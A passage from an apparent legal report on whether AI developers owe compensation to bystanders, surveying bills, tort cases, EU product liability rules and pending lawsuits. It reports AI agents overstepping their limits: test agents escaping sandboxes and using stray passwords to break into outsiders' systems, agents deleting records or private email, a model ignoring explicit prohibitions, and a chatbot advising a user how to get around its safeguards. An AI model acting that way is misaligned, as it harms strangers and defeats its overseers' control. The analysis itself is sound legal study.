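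The Act would exempt deployers, users, cloud providers, universities and others from liability unless a frontier developer controls them. They could still sue under the Act, and other laws would still apply to them. A hospital that deployed the model could therefore sue under the Act over a disaster while its patients sued the hospital for negligence over the same disaster.

The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a defence that California's AB 316 already restricts. Taking reasonable care would be no defence either. The developer could still argue that its model had not caused the harm, that the harm fell below the thresholds or that its contribution was too remote. It could not use its terms of service to send victims to arbitration or limit what they recover. It also could not make its customers cover its liability, because a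 business that had no way of testing the model could then end up paying for the harm.

The ARCH Act does not exclude people who act maliciously. A criminal who hijacked a model and was among those injured would count as a "person suffering catastrophic harm". A court would probably reject his claim on the principle applied in *Barker v. Kallash*, the pipe-bomb case, but an explicit exclusion like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would be safer.

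### Three hard cases

Consider an imaginary bookkeeping company that uses an AI agent running on a frontier model.

A bakery pays the company to keep its accounts. The owner does not know about the agent. The agent deletes three years of sales records that it had permission to edit, and the bakery loses $60,000.

A clerk at the company has to use the agent or lose his job. While it looks for a missing receipt, the agent finds a saved password, breaks into his private email and deletes his messages. He spends $6,000 recovering them.

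A woman has never used a developer's model, but her brother once pasted her medical letter into the developer's chatbot. The developer kept the conversation, and one of its test agents publishes the letter online.

The table shows which definitions each of them could rely on. For the older laws, the developer counts as the company running the dangerous activity, and the bookkeeping company counts as its business customer.

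| Law or bill | The bakery | The clerk | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Yes | No, he knowingly used the agent | Yes |
| US launch statute | Yes, a customer's customer is not on the list | Doubtful, since his employer agrees to bear his losses | She is a third party, but the insurance covers only injury and property |
| Price-Anderson Act | Yes | Yes, except for workers' compensation | No, a leak is not a covered harm |
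| EU drone rules | Yes | Yes, if he could not refuse | Yes |
| H 5224 (2025) | Probably | Probably not | She is a non-user, but may lack "actual harm" |
| H 8052 (2026) | Yes, unless the bookkeeping company was careless | Yes, unless he or his employer was careless | Perhaps, if a leak counts as an injury |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably | Depends on what "third party" means | Probably |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably not, as the agent had permission to edit the records | Yes, if the safeguards were inadequate | Probably not, as the developer already had the letter |
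| ARCH Act | Only if part of a catastrophe | Only if part of a catastrophe | Only if part of a catastrophe |

Most of the definitions cover the bakery. But if the bookkeeping company had given the bakery's owner a login and she had asked the agent a few questions about her taxes, she would probably be a user under H 5224, even if her questions had nothing to do with the deletion. Reading "non-user" the way the launch statute treats contractors would avoid this, because only involvement in the harmful task would count. H 8052 would protect her either way.

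The woman is the clearest outsider of the three, since she had no part in the developer's business and did not even give it her letter. Yet she could easily go without compensation, because H 5224 requires actual harm of the sort needed for negligence, and embarrassment alone often does not qualify. A hacking law would help her more if somebody else's agent had stolen the letter from the developer's servers, but she would still need to show damage or loss, which is difficult when a thief only makes a copy. A bill meant to protect people like her would have to name privacy among the harms it covers.

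The definitions differ most in how they treat the clerk. A rule based on use leaves him out, even though he would have lost his job if he had refused to use the agent. The drone guidance would treat him as uninvolved because he had no real choice. A legislature could borrow that approach for AI by adding a sentence to the definition of "non-user" that covers employees required to use the system by their employer. The developer would object that it cannot know how each customer treats its staff, but it can stop its agent from breaking into private email accounts without knowing this.

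## What do developers already owe to strangers?

A frontier developer already owes reasonable care to anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage. The duty comes from general tort law, so it does not depend on a contract or an AI statute. It is much weaker when a stranger loses only money, data or peace of mind, and those were the main losses in the incidents of 2026. In the European Union, new rules will soon let individuals claim for some kinds of harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless.

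### How strangers gained the right to sue

For much of the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to him, a limit lawyers call the privity rule. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the claim of a man injured when a mail coach broke down, because he had no contract with the coach's supplier. One judge warned that if courts went one step beyond the contract, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty".

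Courts allowed exceptions for especially dangerous goods, such as mislabeled poison. The New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) widened these exceptions so far that little of the rule remained. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of bad wood crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car.

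Under Cardozo's test, a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product will probably endanger people when carelessly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. He wrote of this duty, "We have put its source in the law." *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a textbook that credits him with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". MacPherson used the car himself, but Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the decision meant that an injured pedestrian could sue Buick too.

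Britain followed with the House of Lords' *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), usually called *Donoghue v. Stevenson*. Mrs Donoghue said she fell ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought it for her, so she had no contract with anyone. Lord Buckmaster would have rejected her claim because he thought judges could not add to the common law just to help a deserving case, but the majority disagreed, three votes to two.

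Lord Atkin, in the majority, asked whether the manufacturer owed a duty to a consumer who could not have inspected the drink. He answered with a general principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind.

Ruth Keller, the patient in the travel-agent example, has no contract with the model's developer. Under these cases, that first obstacle does not defeat her claim.

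In the Buick decision, Cardozo left open whether the wheel's maker would also have owed MacPherson a duty. The developer might point to this gap, since a frontier model inside somebody else's travel product is more like the wheel than the car, but later courts have largely filled it. Sharkey cites a California ruling that component makers can be strictly liable for defects, and she concludes that a model's developer may be liable for a defective component even if it tries to disclaim responsibility.

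### How far ahead must a developer look?

Twelve years after the Buick case, Cardozo limited the duty in the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked some scales at the other end of the platform onto Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case because nothing about a small parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested any danger to a person standing so far away. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed".

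Judge Andrews disagreed. He thought everyone owes a duty to the world at large, so a careless person should be liable to anyone he hurts, provided the carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury. American courts still differ over whether to treat foreseeability mainly as a question of duty or of proximate cause. The choice matters in practice because judges usually decide duty, while juries usually decide proximate cause.

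An imaginary case shows how the two approaches could differ. An AI agent sends a clinic the same fax 300 times because its developer was careless. The developer could have foreseen wasted paper, but the fax machine has a hidden fault, catches fire and burns a visitor. Andrews might allow the visitor's claim, but Cardozo would probably reject it because a repeated fax does not normally threaten anyone's safety.

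Ruth Keller's case is easier. Cardozo accepted that a defendant need not foresee exactly how an accident happens, so it would not help the developer's lawyer to say that nobody could foresee a business trip to Ghana ending in an allergic reaction to penicillin. Keller would have to show only that a reasonable developer would have expected an agent to misuse a password it found and damage somebody's records, and that damaged medical records can injure patients. Since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents used stray passwords to enter outsiders' systems, no frontier developer could plausibly say that the agent's behavior was a surprise.

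### Bystanders and defective products

In the 1960s, American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. At first it was unclear whether this liability extended to people who had neither bought nor used the product. The California Supreme Court decided in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) that it did.

Sandra Elmore's car was six weeks old when a driver behind her saw sparks underneath it. Elmore's car swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the crash. The court held that both women could take their claims to a jury, and that both the manufacturer and the retailer could be strictly liable to a bystander.

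It added that bystanders should, "if anything", have greater protection than users. A buyer can inspect a car or choose a reputable brand, but an oncoming driver can do neither. Similar reasoning supports excluding customers from the working definition of a bystander.

Product liability is less useful against an AI developer than *Elmore* might suggest because, as Ramakrishnan notes, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey wants courts to stop asking whether a thing is tangible and to treat AI as a product because of the scale of the harm it can cause.

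Even if courts agree with her, a bystander may still have to prove something close to carelessness. Elmore's drive shaft had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from the car's design. An AI model's tendency to use stolen passwords is a design defect, because every copy of the model shares it. For design defects, most American courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is similar to asking whether the maker acted reasonably.

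Product liability also normally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product. Ramakrishnan points out that it therefore does not cover harm from a developer's internal tests, from stolen models or from many free releases. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not supplying them to anyone, so Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence, which also applies to careless testing.

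### Which harms count?

The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property. If an AI agent wrecks a factory's machines, the owner can also claim the profits lost while the machines are out of action. People have much less protection against other kinds of harm.

| Harm to a stranger | Can she usually claim in negligence? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Yes | Ruth Keller's allergic reaction |
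| Damage to physical property | Yes, including the financial loss that follows | The factory's machines |
| Purely financial loss | Usually not | An agent tricks someone into sending it money |
| Distress | Only in narrow circumstances | Claude reads a stranger's chat history |
| Deleted data | Unclear, since courts disagree on whether data is property | Claude apparently deletes a stranger's account |
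| The cost of investigating a break-in | Doubtful if nothing was damaged | Hugging Face's staff analyse 17,000 logged events |
| Loss of liberty | Usually not | A shop's security system locks in an innocent customer |

Two classic American cases applied the already long-standing rule on financial loss. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The business that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs, but the Supreme Court rejected its claim because it did not own the ship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit, and New York's highest court would not let it sue the accountants for negligence. Courts worry that without this rule, one mistake could expose a defendant to claims from an unlimited number of people.

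Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. The parrot starts making clever-sounding predictions about the market, and someone buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes her nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. Under existing doctrine, an AI developer whose agent defrauds a stranger is in much the same position as the trader, although most people would see a large difference between the two cases.

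A person can claim for distress if, for example, she was in physical danger or saw someone close to her die. Courts have been reluctant to go further. In a 2011 New Jersey case, vegetarians who had unknowingly eaten meat at a restaurant could not recover damages for their distress.

Hugging Face may struggle to recover its losses from a break-in under tort law. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to treat unwanted emails to Intel's staff as a trespass, because they had not damaged the company's computers or impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law offers the company no compensation. Hugging Face could try to argue that machines it had to rebuild were damaged property.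 The federal hacking law counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss, but it bars claims for negligent software design.

### A duty to prevent wrongdoing by AI agents

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill these gaps with a new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be serious crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. The duty would cover the fraudulent agent and one that deliberately caused someone extreme distress. A victim would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. Rhode Island's bills use a similar comparison with human wrongdoing but do not require proof of carelessness.

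He rejects simpler solutions because they would cover too much. A general duty to avoid causing distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to. A general duty to avoid helping fraudsters could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former student committed fraud online.

Ramakrishnan justifies the new duty partly on the grounds that some developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating them as a result. This is perhaps his weakest argument, because few victims will have relied on those promises or even heard of them. He also notes that judges have created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did with invasion of privacy.

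His strongest argument is that the developer made the agent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The loss was purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. A developer has more influence over its model's character than a bank has over an employee's, and it can run thousands of tests before the model deals with anyone.

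One difficult case is a model that learns someone's secrets in confidence and then publishes them. The closest tort for humans requires at least recklessness, so a duty based on ordinary carelessness would go further than existing law. Ramakrishnan still finds the argument for such a duty compelling, though he expects it to be expensive for developers.

The new duty would do less for people whom an agent harms through incompetence. The bakery in the earlier example lost three years of sales records when a bookkeeping agent deleted files it had permission to edit. A human bookkeeper who did the same by accident would have been careless, but she would not have committed a crime or an intentional tort. Ramakrishnan suggests a second version of the duty, based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. This version would help the bakery because hardly anyone expects a bookkeeping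 system to delete records. Courts would need to apply it cautiously, since a developer's advertising could give people unrealistic expectations of a system.

### How much care is reasonable?

Even when a developer owes a duty, it only has to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care is the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose.

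In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later made up an excuse. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board.

Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

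B < P × L.

He concluded that in a busy wartime harbour the barge should have had an attendant during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away.

Hand started from the fact that every vessel sometimes breaks loose. Developers should probably assume that the sealed environments in which they test their models will sometimes fail to contain them. Suppose a developer plans a month of hacking tests. In this invented example, there is a 2% chance that an agent will reach the internet and attack strangers, who would lose $30 million on average. Having a second engineer check the network settings would cost $5,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%. Running the tests on machines with no outside connection would cost another $200,000 and cut it to 0.1%.

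The engineer's check reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points, and 1.5% of $30 million is $450,000, so skipping a $5,000 check would clearly be negligent. The separate machines would reduce the risk by only another 0.4 points, worth $120,000, so the formula does not initially require them, though new facts can change that.

| Situation | Cost of the precaution | Expected loss it prevents | Negligent to skip it? |
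|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the network settings | $5,000 | $450,000 | Yes |
| Adding separate machines | $200,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Adding separate machines after an earlier escape, when the developer puts the risk with checks alone at 2% | $200,000 | $570,000 | Yes |
| Adding separate machines for a more capable model that could do $100 million of damage | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes |

The third row resembles OpenAI's position when it resumed testing on 7 July 2026, after several warnings since late May. Because of those warnings, the right precautions were stricter in July than in May.

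Hand did not assign numbers in the barge case, and juries seldom make such calculations. Nobody has good figures for how often test agents escape, and the developer knows far more about the risk than a victim does. The burden of precaution can also include benefits that other people lose when a developer delays or restricts a useful model. Ramakrishnan sees the ability to consider these benefits as an advantage of negligence over stricter rules.

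### Industry custom and suppliers' mistakes

Showing that rivals took no greater precautions helps a developer's defense but does not prove that it took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, letting test agents onto the internet does not become reasonable just because several AI companies did it in the same year.

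Courts usually treat falling below the industry's standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Voluntary standards can therefore acquire legal force, and Kierans and colleagues expect this to happen with the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. A developer sued for negligence would then have to explain to a jury why it ignored the framework.

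Developers also cannot hand over all responsibility to a contractor. Buick had bought its wheels from a reputable company that had supplied 80,000 of them without a known failure. The New York Court of Appeals held that Buick still had to run "ordinary and simple tests" on the parts it used. Anthropic was in a comparable position when Irregular supplied a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A lawyer for one of the hacked companies would ask whether anyone at Anthropic had run an ordinary and simple test, such as trying to open a web page from inside the environment.

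### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A bystander cannot sue under SB 53, but she could show a jury that the developer had broken its own published rules.

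Such evidence has limits. A company's internal rules do not determine what the law requires, since the company may have promised more or less than reasonable care. And if courts treated every broken promise as negligence, companies would write vaguer frameworks. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal risk, but Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers.

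Liability could plausibly encourage developers to investigate risks or discourage them from doing so, because records of good tests help a company in court but records of a warning that staff ignored help the person suing it. Rules that require developers to investigate and report are therefore a useful addition to liability, because a company cannot avoid those rules by choosing not to look for problems.

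### Who must report an incident?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it involved this kind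 of deception.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would make all three states' rules national. Developers would report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. The draft would preserve common-law claims, so a stranger could still sue for negligence.

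Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's because it includes serious harm to property as well as deaths and injuries.

These reports go to governments, and none of the three American state laws was written mainly to warn individual victims. American data-breach laws do require companies to tell people whose personal information has leaked, but that duty falls mostly on the company that held the data, which in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is the company that was attacked.

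The gap could endanger someone like Ruth Keller. Suppose the developer discovers on the first of the month that its agent has merged two patients' records, and Keller's doctor prescribes penicillin on the thirtieth. Under SB 53, the developer would not have to report the error until the thirtieth, because nobody had been hurt before then.

General tort law is more helpful here. Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the original conduct was blameless. Sharkey notes that manufacturers can also have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. Calling the clinic would have been almost no burden to the developer, so under Hand's formula, reasonable care would plainly require it.

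If a developer breaks a reporting law, the violation can be evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this applies when the law was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. The victim must also show that the delay made the harm worse. A late report could not have caused a break-in that was already over, but it might have given stolen passwords longer to circulate.

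### What developers tell their models about strangers

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, including towards people other than users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with. If it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution's standards of a good professional also include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

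OpenAI's Model Spec addresses harm to bystanders partly through its rules on side effects. Versions from 2025 direct an agent to stay within the scope its user has agreed to and to limit unwanted consequences of its work, including harm to third parties. They also direct models to treat instructions found on a web page as information, not orders, which would protect Ruth Keller if a stranger had planted commands on a hotel's site.

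A bystander's lawyer could use these documents to show that the developer had thought about harm to outsiders, which would make it hard for the developer to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. The lawyer could also use them as evidence of what the developer considered proper behaviour for an agent. If an agent lied to a hotel clerk, for example, the developer would struggle to tell a jury that it had intended the agent to do so.

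However, an agent's disobedience does not prove that its developer was careless, just as a nurse's mistake does not prove that her hospital trained her badly. Whether the developer was careless depends mainly on what it did to make the model follow the document, and what it did when tests showed that the model sometimes would not. Written instructions are not enough on their own. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often carried on despite an explicit prohibition it had read a few turns earlier. A developer with results like these would need other safeguards, such as blocking the connection.

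Courts also should not give the documents so much weight that a company that published nothing about strangers is legally safer than one that set its models a high standard. They can avoid this by treating the documents as evidence of what developers know and can achieve, and expecting the same of companies that publish none.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software is a product, which avoids the dispute in American courts over whether it is one. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Each member state must write the rules into its own law.

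Any individual who suffers a kind of harm the law covers from a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not she bought or used it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

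If Ruth Keller lived in Lyon, she could claim for her injury against the travel-software company as the maker of the agent. She could also claim against the model's developer, as the maker of a component, if the model had made the agent defective. She would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she had presented a plausible case, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. It would presume a defect in any of these situations:

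- a company failed to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court would presume that the defect caused the injury if the product was defective and the injury was typical of that defect. If the technology was so complex that proof was excessively difficult, Keller would need to show only that a defect, or the causal link, was likely. The companies could then try to rebut the presumption. They could also avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence could become important for frontier models, whose developers often discover new behaviour only after release.

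The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction of data, but not property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy by themselves. The bakery would get nothing for its sales records, both because it is a business and because the data was professional. If an agent deleted an individual's family photographs, that person would have a better claim under the Directive than under most American negligence law.

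Hugging Face could not claim either, since it is a company. Individuals harmed by a developer's internal tests could also struggle to claim, because a maker is not liable for a product it has not placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI sold one of the two models behind the break-in, but it had switched off the filters for its tests, so a court would have to decide whether the tested version was still the same product as the one sold.

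The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Kierans and colleagues quote its definition of a duty of care, which covered fundamental rights as well as life, physical integrity and property. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

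If an AI agent breaks into a European company's systems, the company must therefore rely largely on its own country's fault-based liability law. German law, like the law in most US states, gives limited protection against purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while French law gives more.

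## What has happened when non-users sued?

Non-users have sued AI developers over false statements, sexual images, killings and hacking, but none appears to have won damages at trial from a frontier model developer. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in 2025. Most of the other cases are at an early stage, and much of the public information about them is unproven allegation. The fullest trial record of harm to a bystander comes from a case about driver-assistance software, in which a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

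Users and their families have brought many more cases. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) counted more than 30 suits by early September over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. A mother who sues over her son's suicide may never have used the chatbot herself, but her claim depends mainly on its effect on him as a user.

### False statements and fake images

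A defamation claimant usually has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else and was at least careless in doing so. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist discovered that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

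In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors. She also found that Walters had suffered no loss. As a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, but he had not shown even carelessness. Her reasoning on carelessness matters most for other bystanders. She would not infer negligence merely because a model makes things up, and Walters had not identified a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Courts in other states do not have to follow her ruling.

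Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on its facts than Walters did. It sued Google in March 2025 because AI-written summaries in Google's search results said the state's attorney general was suing it. He had in fact sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the summaries, and it wants more than $100 million. If that is true, it can point to readers who believed the statement and to money it lost, which Walters could not. The two sides spent much of 2025 arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. In August 2025, Meta settled a similar claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had wrongly linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

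Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over explicit images that Grok allegedly made from photographs of her at users' request. According to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), she sued only the company, not the users. Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of privacy statutes. The last two could matter most, because negligence law rarely compensates people for distress alone.

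Companies in this position often invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* finds that courts used to dismiss most claims about harmful algorithms early, but now let more of them proceed. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. That argument seems stronger against xAI, because Grok makes the pictures itself.

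If a claimant persuades a court that a chatbot's output is the company's own speech, the company can then claim First Amendment protection. That defense would help the company less in a defamation case than in a case about advice, because the Constitution gives false statements of fact only limited protection.

People shown in fake sexual images can also have them removed without going to court, though they get no compensation this way. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires covered platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, according to Axios.

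### Suzanne Adams and her son

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police say he killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

Soelberg's estate brought a separate case in federal court, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case in state court. The judge refused on 13 April 2026, without making any finding about what ChatGPT had done. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he thought that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused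 Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

The two estates make much the same legal claims, including strict liability and negligence, according to Daily Journal (2026). But a jury could decide them differently. It might find Soelberg partly to blame for his own death and reduce his estate's award, whereas Adams did nothing that would reduce her estate's award. OpenAI, however, can argue that a killing is a more remote consequence of a chatbot's flattery than harm to the user. *Elmore*, the drive-shaft case, helps the Adams estate because it lets bystanders in California sue under strict liability. The estate must still prove that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the killing.

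The Adams case is now part of a larger group. In February an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together lawsuits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the original group, mainly about psychological harm to users. The Adams case raises some of the same questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product, but it may be the only one in which the court has to decide what OpenAI owed to the people around its users.

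Another woman got help from a court much faster. She alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. On 13 April 2026, within days of her lawsuit, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and the judge had not decided whether OpenAI was at fault, but for someone in danger, such an order may be more useful than damages years later.

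### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account.

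The two sides disagree about why OpenAI did not call the police. The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators thought the conversations showed a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. Bond reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies this and says public relations had no part in the decision.

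Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints on 2 September. Later that month, the government of British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in California, complaining that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

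OpenAI wants the victims' cases dismissed in the United States and heard in British Columbia. It argues that the witnesses and records are there and that the cases involve local policing, schools, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The move could also reduce what the victims receive, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000 in most cases, while American juries can award far more.

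On 3 December the federal judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep the logs secret. The judge held back conversations about making weapons. Her ruling does not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

The logs matter because the claimants allege both that OpenAI failed to warn anyone and that ChatGPT actively helped Van Rootselaar. They have sued for negligence and for aiding and abetting. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards. If a court finds that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, the claimants can rely on the ordinary duty not to create danger, although OpenAI can still argue that the killer's crime broke the chain of causation. Otherwise, the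 claimants must show a special reason why OpenAI had to protect strangers from her.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law does not normally require people to protect a stranger from somebody else. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known exception. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

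California's Supreme Court held that the victim's parents could sue. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the intended victim or calling the police. The court accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality but wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, even though the therapist had no relationship with the victim.

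Justice Clark, who disagreed, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, who would then be unable to treat them. He expected this to cause more violence.

The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. Within a day of his release, he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the offender had threatened no identifiable victim. California later passed a law that limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

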